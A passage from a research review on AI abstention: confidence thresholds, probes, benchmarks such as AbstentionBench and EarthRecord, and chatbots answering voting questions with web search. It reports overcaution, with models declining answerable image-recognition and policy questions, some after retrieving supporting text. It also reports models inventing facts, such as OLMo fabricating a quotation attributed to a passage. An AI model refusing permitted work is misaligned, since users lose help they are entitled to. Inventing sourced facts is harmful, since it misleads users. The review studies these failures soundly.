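| Low confidence in trial answers | 5.1 / 37.3 | 2.1 / 18.9 | 16.7 / 62.3 | 20.2 / 52.6 |
| Spread of trial answers | 4.8 / 44.9 | 1.3 / 15.3 | 19.4 / 55.5 | 2.6 / 15.3 |
| Phrases, renewal rule | 3.8 / 69.8 | 2.9 / 46.8 | 1.1 / 71.2 | 0.8 / 66.4 |
| Phrases, conformal rule | 5.4 / 70.9 | 5.5 / 48.7 | 3.2 / 73.4 | 2.6 / 75.3 |

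Every rule was close to its target on GSM-MC, whose answerable questions come from the same source as the calibration problems. The length limit stopped 4.50% of answerable questions on GSM-MC but 20.67% on MiP, where even answerable questions need longer traces. On UMWP, where traces are short, the limit stopped almost no questions and missed more than 90% of the ill-posed ones. The same threshold can therefore become too strict or too lax when the type of question changes.

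The phrase rules kept false stops between about 1% and 6% on average, and they detected more ill-posed questions than the other rules on every test. They also cut the tokens the models used on those questions by 38% to 70%. When the models were instead told to answer only if confident, they abstained on 0.5% to 12% of the ill-posed questions.

The conformal guarantee can't explain this success, because MiP and MMLU questions are not exchangeable with GSM8K problems, and the rules that failed on those questions used the same conformal method, so the difference must lie in the signal. When a model works on a hard but well-posed problem, it writes a longer trace and may be unsure of its answer for much of it, but phrases about missing information probably don't become more frequent per thousand tokens. Phrase density is therefore a sensible signal to use across subjects, though only a handful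 of tests support its stability, and it could still fail on another subject.

Some models departed from the averages. With the conformal rule, MiMo-7B had 14.0% false stops on UMWP, and DeepSeek-7B had 13.8% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of two science tests that the researchers added. A false stop here is any stop on an answerable question, including one the model would have got wrong, so some may have prevented a mistake.

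Detection was weaker on the science tests. The phrase rules stopped on only 25% to 32% of the ill-posed questions, while their average false-stop rate was still between 1% and 6%. The length limit did far worse. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it stopped on 42% of the answerable questions and 32% of the ill-posed ones, which is worse than stopping at random. Some of the supposedly ill-posed science questions could still be answered, because deleting the background had left enough information. GPT-5.4 Pro judged 43 of a sample of 50 to be unanswerable, and the conformal rule's detection rate was 36% on those 43, compared with 31% on all 50.

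Of the mathematics tests, UMWP had the lowest detection, mainly because many traces ended before the first check at 250 tokens. DeepSeek-32B was an extreme case, with a detection rate of 4.4% under the conformal rule. Checking every 100 tokens raised detection on UMWP but also caused noticeably more false stops under the conformal rule. One phrase has a density of 0.010 in 100 tokens but 0.004 in 250, so a single stray phrase can strongly affect an early check.

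The UMWP traces also seem to contain less evidence that a question is ill-posed. To estimate a rough ceiling on detection, Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled traces from each test, which a real operator would not have. At a similar rate of false stops, it detected about 63% of the ill-posed questions in UMWP, compared with 80% to 88% in the other three tests. A rule that uses only the trace cannot detect a missing fact if the model never mentions it.

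### Why one probe transferred and another did not

Xie and colleagues also tested a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether a question is ill-posed. They trained it on GSM8K problems and used other GSM8K problems to set its threshold, again for 5% false stops. The cells show false stops and detections as before.

| Model and rule | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
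| DeepSeek-14B, probe | 3.0 / 64.0 | 4.4 / 56.1 | 30.8 / 88.5 | 30.8 / 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-14B, phrases (conformal) | 9.0 / 72.0 | 2.6 / 43.4 | 3.9 / 78.9 | 3.0 / 75.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, probe | 6.0 / 88.0 | 2.6 / 68.0 | 40.4 / 94.2 | 40.6 / 95.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, phrases (conformal) | 4.0 / 88.0 | 6.6 / 68.9 | 5.8 / 82.7 | 6.0 / 86.5 |

On DeepSeek-14B, the probe's false-stop rate rose from 3.00% on GSM-MC to 30.77% on MiP, or 16 of the 52 problems. Its results on GSM8K had shown no sign of this problem. On traces held out from training, it scored activations from an ill-posed question higher than those from a well-posed one 99.8% of the time.

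By contrast, the correctness probe in *Knowing When to Quit* transferred well from GSM8K to olympiad problems. The two experiments differ in several ways, and no one has tested which difference matters most.

One difference is how the researchers measured success. The olympiad comparison used selective accuracy at each abstention rate, which depends only on how the probe ranks the traces. Xie and colleagues counted how many traces crossed a fixed threshold. Suppose that on GSM8K a probe's highest score on each trace is below 0.5 for sound questions and above 0.8 for ill-posed ones, so the operator sets the threshold at 0.5. On a harder test, the scores range from 0.4 to 0.7 for sound questions and are above 0.9 for ill-posed ones. The ranking is still perfect, but the threshold now stops most of the sound questions. This may be partly what happened with DeepSeek-14B on MMLU, where the probe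 stopped on 98% of the ill-posed questions and 31% of the sound ones. The probe's scores still distinguished the two groups, and a higher threshold might have removed many of the false stops. Longer traces would add to the problem because they get more checks.

The correctness probe also learned to predict whether a final answer would be right, which means the same on both sets of problems. The other probe learned to recognize GSM8K questions with nearly all their text deleted, which it could do using clues that have little to do with missing information in general. Xie and colleagues suspect that it relied on a fragile combination of signals. When they restricted it to a single direction in the activations, false stops on MMLU fell from 30.8% to 2.3% for DeepSeek-14B and from 40.6% to 12.8% for Qwen3-14B, but Qwen3-14B's false stops on GSM-MC rose from 6% to 11%.

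Larger studies suggest that good transfer is the exception. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict the quality of a model's output and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. The table shows average scores for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of short-answer questions. The last row gives the scores for the probability the model assigns to its own answer, a measure that needs no training.

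| Signal | Trained on the same set | Trained on several other sets | Trained on one other set, same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Probe on the top layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe outperformed the probability the model assigned to its answer only on data similar to the probe's training data. The choice of layer made a modest difference on such data but a large one on unfamiliar data, so a developer who tests only on familiar data can't tell which design will work on other questions. On longer outputs, such as summaries, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.03 when its training data came from other datasets.

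Stacey and colleagues found that a probe trained on the new data after a shift could still use the information in the activations, so the information had not been lost. The relationship between the activations and correctness had changed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result for probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On three other sets, these probes ranked right answers above wrong ones between 39% and 66% of the time, where 50% is chance. Training on three sets together improved transfer for all five instruction-trained models tested, by as much as 42 percentage points. This fits Kamath and colleagues' finding that examples from a second source help with a third.

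How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Llama model was applied to another set of questions and kept 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome. Similar probes on Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs.

Signals other than probes have had some success. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state calibrated confidence on mathematics problems, and this training gave the lowest calibration error of the methods compared on GPQA and TriviaQA. The paper discusses SimpleQA separately, as a more extreme shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimated confidence from whether a model's repeated answers agree. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, its calibration error was 0.08, compared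 with 0.14 for token probabilities. But a variant of the method did worse than raw token probabilities when the calibration and test questions came from different sets of mathematics problems.

### Detecting unfamiliar questions

A system that could recognize unfamiliar questions could at least avoid relying on its threshold for them. Kamath and colleagues could clearly define "unfamiliar" for BERT because they knew exactly which questions they had trained it on. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is blurred for large language models, which learn from an enormous range of text on the web. The operator of such a model can still ask the narrower question of whether an input resembles those used to set the threshold.

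That paper's own method trains a small additional model on how the language model's activations change from one layer to the next as it reads text from the permitted subject. The method treats inputs that produce unusual changes as unfamiliar. It needs no examples of off-topic questions, which would be hard for an operator to collect in advance.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes another method, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the same text before and after further training on the intended subject. After further training on questions about home insurance, a model might give a question about flood damage a thousand times the probability it did before, but give a question about organic chemistry about the same probability. A single model's probability is low for any text with rare words, even if the subject is familiar, and using the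 ratio avoids this problem.

These detectors share the limitation that Kamath and colleagues found, because they may flag questions the system would answer correctly. They can also miss questions that are unfamiliar only in their facts. A question about last week's election, for example, may look just like thousands of older ones. It is therefore better to respond to a flag by checking the new kind of question than by automatically abstaining.

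A check of an abstention rule on unfamiliar questions should first measure the error rate among the answers the rule releases. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set conformal thresholds on one dataset, with a limit of 10% errors among released answers, and then applied them to another dataset. The tasks were answering factual questions and picking out names in text. The error rate exceeded 10% in 14 of 16 runs.

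Better confidence scores alone could not have made those systems useful. Without abstention, their error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%. Suppose a system would be wrong on a share μ of questions if it answered everything, and the limit is α. Even if it withheld nothing but wrong answers, it would have to abstain on at least

**(μ − α)/(1 − α)**

of the questions. With a limit of 10%, that is 33% of questions when μ is 40%, and 82% when μ is 84%. Kotte therefore advises operators to estimate μ on the new subject before choosing any threshold. This takes some marking. By Kotte's formula, 200 marked answers give the estimate a margin of about 9 percentage points at 90% confidence. If 40% of those 200 answers were wrong, the operator could be fairly sure that the system had to decline at least 24% of questions.

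Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold after each marked answer, which broke the limit in 14 of 16 runs too. This is weak evidence against adjustment, because the paper's formula lowers the threshold when there are too many errors, which releases more answers.

A stricter monitor, which released answers only once it had enough evidence that the error rate was below the limit, stayed within the limit in all 16 runs. On easier material, where the limit was achievable, it still released 65% to 97% of answers. But it needed feedback on the answers it withheld as well as those it released. Kotte proves that if there is no restriction on how the questions can change, a system that gets feedback only on the answers it releases can't guarantee an error limit unless it never answers.

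## Questions that have no definite answer

To choose a confidence threshold for a new kind of question, an operator needs answers that have been marked right or wrong, but some questions have no definite answer to mark against. Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The dose is 25 mg for a 5 kg dog and 100 mg for a 20 kg dog. A model that assumes a weight without saying so can be confident in the rest of its calculation, so a confidence threshold may not stop it from answering.

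The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta. They tested 20 language models on a large collection of answerable and unanswerable questions to see whether the models abstained on the right ones.

### Six situations and the response each calls for

The benchmark combines 20 datasets and covers six situations.

| Situation | Example | Suitable response |
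|---|---|---|
| Missing context | How much prednisone should the dog get? | Ask for the dog's weight |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | Ask which team |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Point out that Orwell didn't write it |
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Say that nobody knows yet |
| Outdated information | What is the audience score of a television series' latest season? | Say that the figure may have changed since training |
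| Subjective question | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | Say that there is no single answer and offer several views |

Asking the user a clarifying question is useful only if the user can supply the missing fact. Some of the questions are about a fixed passage, and for those the model should say that the passage doesn't contain the answer. If a question has a false premise, the model should correct it, and it can do so with complete certainty. A model with web search could look up the audience score, but the models in this test couldn't search the web.

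Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their unanswerable questions by removing information. They took the patient's details out of MediQ, a set of medical questions, and deleted everything before the final question in three sets of mathematics and science problems. Xie and colleagues used the same kind of deletion to find phrases for their stopping rules.

*AbstentionBench* describes its collection as more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, but that figure probably includes answerable ones too. The Inspect Evals reimplementation, hosted by the UK government, has 39,558 questions, counting both kinds.

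The benchmark counts every response in the table as an abstention, so a chatbot that tells the dog's owner only "I don't know" gets as much credit as one that asks for the dog's weight. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses 274 problems that each lack a necessary fact. It distinguishes responses that silently invent the fact, state an assumption, abstain, give a conditional answer or ask for the fact, and it ranks the last two above a general refusal. For the dog, a conditional answer would be to multiply the weight in kilograms by 5 mg, which the owner can use without another exchange.

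### Marking the responses

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time and missed 17% of the responses they had marked as abstentions. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, agreed with the annotators only slightly more often, 89% of the time. For each question, the judge's instructions included a label for whether the model being tested should have abstained. Although the instructions included a warning that the labels could be wrong, the labels may have biased the judge towards agreeing with them.

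Hedged answers are particularly hard to classify. *MARO* (2026) compared several systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. When a question was unanswerable, one system usually acknowledged that information was missing and then offered related information. It handled these questions well if a hedge counts as an abstention, but failed nearly all of them if a hedge counts as an answer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which tested four models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also found that the choice of judge changed how safe the models appeared.

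### Larger models and reasoning models

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The table shows averages across the datasets for some of the models. DeepSeek R1 Distill is Llama 3.3 70B with additional training in reasoning, and s1.1 is Qwen2.5 32B with such training.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
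|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Model size made almost no difference to recall. Llama 3.1 405B has about fifty times as many parameters as the 8B version, but its recall was only two points higher.

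Reasoning training lowered recall by 20 percentage points in one pair of models and 28 in the other. The average of these is the 24% drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report, so their figure is in percentage points. Relative to the original recall, the losses were about 30% and 39%. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training helps most. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, similar to the ordinary models, but there is no version of o1 without reasoning training to compare it with.

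Recall varied widely between subjects, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to close to zero on MediQ. The MediQ result may not apply to every model, because Inspect Evals measured 37% recall for Llama 3.1 8B on a sample of at most 100 MediQ questions. Even so, that model answered most of the questions without any information about the patient.

When models fail to abstain, they often invent facts. One passage said only that a college counsellor was advising Betty and James, and the question was which of them wanted to study science or engineering. OLMo 7B, the weakest model at abstaining, made up a sentence about Betty's plans, presented it as a quotation from the passage and answered "Betty". *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes such errors as answers to a different question from the one the user asked. The model has in effect added a fact to the question,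 and its answer may be right for the altered version.

These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are poor evidence of how current models behave, but comparisons between related models are still informative.

### More reasoning did not help

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the reasoning budget of s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Larger budgets raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its recall did not improve on school mathematics problems with the context deleted and fell on the UMWP arithmetic problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed a similar pattern on two sets of science and mathematics questions. On the other two sets, it often finished in fewer than 512 tokens, so a larger limit had little effect.

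On graduate-level science questions, o1's recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two mathematics sets, it varied by no more than three percentage points.

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the cause is the reward used in training. Reasoning models usually learn from problems whose answers a program can check, and they earn a reward only for a correct answer. This training creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe in right-or-wrong marking.

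The benchmark results give this explanation only modest support. The two reasoning models with the large drops learned mainly by imitating the traces of other reasoning models and did not receive such rewards. A more direct test used Tülu, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The stage that rewards right answers lowered recall from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

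Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) complicate the explanation further in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. They gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model standard mathematics training, which included a reward for right answers, and tested it on AbstentionBench. Training lowered recall from 59.5% to 49.9% when the instructions encouraged abstention, but raised it from 38.7% to 45.2% when the instructions didn't mention abstention. However, they started from a base model, so part of the rise may have come from learning to respond as an assistant.

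First training the model to compare pairs of reasoning traces and judge which was more trustworthy improved the final model's results by 2.2 points in mathematics and by 5.6 points on a combined measure of recall and needless abstention. Another approach is to change the reward for reasoning itself. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models abstain better on underspecified tasks when training rewards efficient reasoning.

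### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model can fail to abstain even after identifying a missing fact. One question in AbstentionBench asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, but the context that gave the ladder's length and the speed of its base has been deleted. The reasoning trace from the model s1.1 includes several remarks that the problem doesn't give the length. The model then tried lengths of 5, 6 and 3√2 metres, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and gave 6√2 as its final answer.

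Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models identify missing information in a question but answer anyway. They used a language model to judge whether each response identified the missing information and whether its final answer abstained. These judgments matched those of human annotators about 96% of the time on both measures. The two models tested identified the missing information in 45% and 53% of cases but abstained in only 19% and 21%, so each abstained in about 40% of the cases where it had identified the missing information.

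The Judge-Then-Solve method trains a model to begin its reasoning by stating whether the question is answerable. If the model judges the question unanswerable, it must stop and abstain. The model first imitates 1,091 examples of this format. It then earns rewards for following the format, acting in line with its verdict, and either solving an answerable question or abstaining on an unanswerable one.

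The next table compares this method with two simpler ones. One instructs the model to check for missing information before solving, and the other trains it by rewarding the right outcome without requiring a verdict. The last column estimates the share of all answerable questions that each model got right, by multiplying the share it answered by its accuracy on those.

| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Right on answerable questions |
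|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, unchanged | 45% | 19% | ≈92% |
| with an instruction | 57% | 53% | ≈89% |
| with outcome rewards | 65% | 53% | ≈90% |
| with Judge-Then-Solve | 89% | 89% | ≈80% |
| Qwen3 30B, unchanged | 53% | 21% | ≈98% |
| with an instruction | 73% | 66% | ≈93% |
| with outcome rewards | 69% | 64% | ≈95% |
| with Judge-Then-Solve | 73% | 72% | ≈88% |

After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models abstained on more than 99% of the questions where they noticed a gap. Responses to questions with missing facts also fell from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. But Qwen3 still failed to notice the gap in 27% of cases, about the same as with the instruction alone, so the training mainly improved what that model did after noticing a gap.

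Gu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on answerable questions as mild, and their accuracy figures fall by only 4 to 5 points. Those figures exclude the questions the models declined to answer. When those questions are included, accuracy falls by about 12 points for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen3.

Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many questions lack a necessary fact. For DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve does better than the instruction if more than about 22% do. For Qwen3, the threshold is about 42%. Both thresholds come from the figures in the table and assume a one-point penalty for a wrong or unsupported answer. A medical chatbot might well receive that high a share of incomplete questions, but a tool for solving textbook exercises probably wouldn't.

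Training on questions with missing facts can also change how models reason about answerable ones. After the simpler training with outcome rewards, Qwen3's average reasoning trace on olympiad mathematics fell from 44,000 tokens to 34,800, and a model used as a judge counted 40% fewer unproductive hesitations. The share of problems Qwen3 solved at least once in eight attempts barely rose, from 86.4% to 86.9%.

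Models may find false facts harder to handle than missing ones. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem about 14 items that doesn't state a price. When the question was "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", the model said it couldn't determine the total. When the question instead included an invented price of $3 each, it answered $42 without comment. That could be reasonable if the user wanted the model to assume that price. But in other cases models attributed the invented fact to the source text, which was plainly wrong.

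### Training a model to name the missing fact

In an example from Gu and colleagues, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to one friend and a quarter to another, then eats two slices. The question is how many slices are left. The trained model declines to answer and gives the missing starting number of slices as the reason. This is much more useful than "I don't know" because the user can see what to add. The model could also have given the conditional answer that a pizza with n slices at the start has 5n/12 − 2 left, which is three for a pizza cut into twelve.

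*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards such explanations. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judges that it has correctly identified what is missing, either in a statement or a question to the user. On an answerable question, it earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

The penalty for needless abstention determines how cautious the model should be. Let s be the probability that a question is answerable, p the chance of solving it if it is, and k the penalty. Answering earns sp on average. Abstaining with a correct explanation earns (1 − s) − ks, so abstaining is better when

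**s < 1/(1 + k + p).**

If p is 0.57, roughly the trained model's accuracy, and the penalty is 1, the model should abstain when s, the probability that the question is answerable, is below 0.39. Without a penalty, the threshold rises to 0.64, so the model should abstain on many questions that are probably answerable.

The results agree with this. The table shows the effect of different kinds of training on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

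| Version | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Named the missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained on answerable questions only | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained on both kinds, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
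| Trained on both kinds, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The third row is better evidence for Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation than anything in their own experiments. A model trained only on answerable questions almost stopped abstaining, while the same model trained on both kinds abstained on 68% of the unanswerable ones. However, the model trained only on answerable questions scored ten points higher on those questions. Liang and colleagues say that training on both kinds preserves performance on answerable questions, but this is true only compared with the untrained model.

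A prompt with five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, produced most of the increase in abstention without any training. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were warranted). They doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying problem, but it is an easy first step for an operator who can't retrain a model.

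The gains were smaller on tests that didn't resemble the training data. On Abstain-QA, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%. Liang and colleagues drew their main test from the same datasets as part of the training material, so the larger gains on that test partly reflect training on similar material.

### Current models and excessive abstention

Even among recent models, larger ones don't always abstain better. *TIAR* trained models with 8 billion parameters and compared them with three much larger proprietary models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on parts of AbstentionBench. On questions with unknown answers, TIAR scored higher than all three on the combined measure of recall and precision. It was less clearly better than TruthRL, which it builds on, scoring higher on 17 of 31 datasets or parts of datasets.

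Kirichenko and colleagues wrote that models rarely abstained when they should have answered, but the Inspect Evals results differed. Llama 3.1 8B had about the same recall as in the original paper, 66%, but its precision was only 54%, meaning that nearly half of its abstentions were on answerable questions.

Some newer models abstain far more than others. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight newer models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. One version of the questions included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The table shows four of the models. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the published scores.

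| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Right, right answer present | Wrong, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | ≈34% | ≈3% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | ≈45% | ≈19% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | ≈56% | ≈38% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | ≈58% | ≈42% | 2.1% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only five points across the eight models. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol chose the right answer 58% of the time when it was available, but nearly always chose a wrong one when it was removed. The model apparently picked the most plausible option without checking whether any of the options was true.

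Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false, because a right answer was available. But a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain. When Astra answered, it was right about 92% of the time. If it had answered everything and done as well as Sol, it would have given about 23 more right answers and about 39 more wrong ones per hundred questions. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, Astra's caution was probably worthwhile, although it would be excessive for a user who can easily check the answers. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the supposed right answers may be wrong.

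*EarthRecord* (2026) provides clearer evidence of excessive abstention. It tested AI agents on questions about changes to land in satellite images. Twelve questions lacked the evidence needed for an answer, and each model attempted them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 runs, much better than most of the older models did on AbstentionBench.

However, three of these models also declined many questions that required them to recognize something in the images. GPT-6.1 Sol declined in 30% of those runs, GPT-6 Astra in 39% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 43%. They usually gave up after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 declined in only 4% of the recognition runs, yet it abstained in 35 of the 36 runs that lacked enough evidence for an answer, so a model can handle unanswerable questions well without declining many recognition questions.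 GPT-6.1 Terra declined 28 recognition questions every time, and Opus 5.5 answered 15 of those correctly every time.

Strict instructions can have the same effect. One of the systems in *MARO* was instructed to refuse whenever the policy reports didn't support an answer. It refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. In about half of these needless refusals, the system had already retrieved a passage that supported the answer.

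## Chatbots with web search on facts that change

The correct answer to a question can change within a month, as when a registration deadline moves, a benefit rate rises or a mayor leaves office. AA-Omniscience measures what a model remembers, but most chatbots can now search the web for such facts instead of remembering them. They still have to judge whether the pages they find settle the question for this user at this time.

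### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers the first ten weeks of a project in which the British fact-checking charity asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Some of these questions were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

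The markers used five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Two of these concern confidence. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations, and timeliness includes whether it recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date. These criteria apply to the wording of an answer, so they don't produce a probability to compare with a threshold.

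The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases, a chatbot clearly contradicted its earlier answers, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

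A chatbot's answer should change when the fact changes, such as when a benefit rate rises. If nothing has changed, at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong, and someone who asks only once can't tell whether theirs is correct. An operator could have the system answer the question several times and abstain when the answers disagree, as in methods based on semantic entropy. This would catch some of the inconsistent answers, but a system that keeps finding the same outdated page may give the same wrong answer every time.

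The Open Data Institute (ODI) found a similar pattern when it tested language models on British government information. The models were generally accurate, but each gave some significantly wrong answers, so a person asking about tax, for example, could still be misled.

In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and three Gemini models about false claims just before it published a fact check, and again once the fact check was online. Over five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Five of those six repeated an earlier mistake. Grok and one Gemini model used a fact check to correct their answers about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models still identified it as real.

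These are counts of errors, not error rates, and Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people. Google objected that the trial used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also said that the developer interface differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. X did not respond. The use of links may explain some of the errors, but a model that can't access an image should abstain rather than call it real.

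### Tests of voting information

Voting rules are a hard case for web search because they differ between states, and sometimes between counties, and change from one election to the next. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and online manipulation, describes a test built around these differences.

For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five prompts about past controversies or disputed claims. They gave these in English and Spanish to the default consumer models of six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and collected 400 responses from each. They assessed whether answers were clear, complete and up to date, how the models handled disputed claims, what kinds of sources they cited, and whether answer quality differed between the two languages.

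Published error rates for chatbots vary widely. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 9% of ChatGPT's responses, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's, on subjects that included Iran and the economy. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. A voter guide contains many facts, any of which could be wrong, so error rates for guides are hard to compare with those for single questions about a deadline.

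At the other extreme, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in January and February 2026. The error rates in a first round the previous autumn were 8.2% and 6.9%, but the two rounds are not fully comparable because the first covered six states and the second only three. Also, at least 79 of the 402 responses were only lists of links, which could hardly contain a factual error.

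An answer without errors can still leave a voter badly informed. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out some of the declared candidates 88.9% of the time. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its responses, but in 88.2% of its responses about where to find the nearest polling place. States United attributes the higher rate to the fact that a chatbot doesn't know the voter's address and has to send the voter to the official lookup tool. A chatbot can always produce a plausible date for a registration deadline, so it doesn't have to refer the voter elsewhere.

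From about 2 February, partway through the study, Google replaced its summaries with links alone for many election questions, and the typical response shrank from about 225 words to nine. In effect, Google abstained on a whole subject, whether or not its system had found a good answer. The change also removed useful guidance, because the summaries had mentioned an official state site 55.6% of the time, while the lists of nearly ten links didn't indicate which ones to trust.

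### Checking a page against the question

Search can support an answer only if the system finds a page that addresses the question, is current, comes from a reliable source and supports the exact claim in the answer. A page can easily meet most of these conditions without meeting all of them.

Official sites are the best source for voting rules because, as States United points out, the office that publishes a deadline also administers it, so changes appear there first. Reliability is hardest to judge where there are few authoritative pages. ISD calls such gaps data voids and notes that hostile groups can target them to influence chatbots. AI summaries also often link to sources that do not support them. In a study for *The New York Times* cited by States United, Google's summaries did this 37% to 56% of the time, depending on the model, though the study used general questions rather than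 questions about elections.

To see how the checks work together, suppose a voter asks a chatbot on 28 September 2026 for the last day to register for the November election. The voter hasn't named a state, so the chatbot must first ask which one. It then finds four pages, all invented for this example.

| Page | Date it gives | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| News article from 2024 | 7 October | Addresses the question but is out of date |
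| State page on postal ballots | 23 October | Official and current but about a different deadline |
| Undated guide on a campaign site | 13 October | Addresses the question, but its age and reliability are unknown |
| State registration page, updated 21 September 2026 | 5 October by post, 13 October online | Passes if the answer distinguishes the two methods |

The campaign site's date is right for online registration, but a chatbot that answered only "13 October" would mislead anyone planning to register by post, even if it cited the official page. The right response depends on what the search found and exactly what the voter asked.

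| Situation | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The voter asks for the date of the election itself | Answer: 3 November |
| The search finds the state registration page | Answer with a date: 5 October by post or 13 October online, as of 21 September |
| The search finds only the other three pages | Give no deadline and refer the voter to the state election office |
| A court is reviewing the online deadline, and the voter asks how it will rule | Abstain on the ruling and suggest registering by 5 October |

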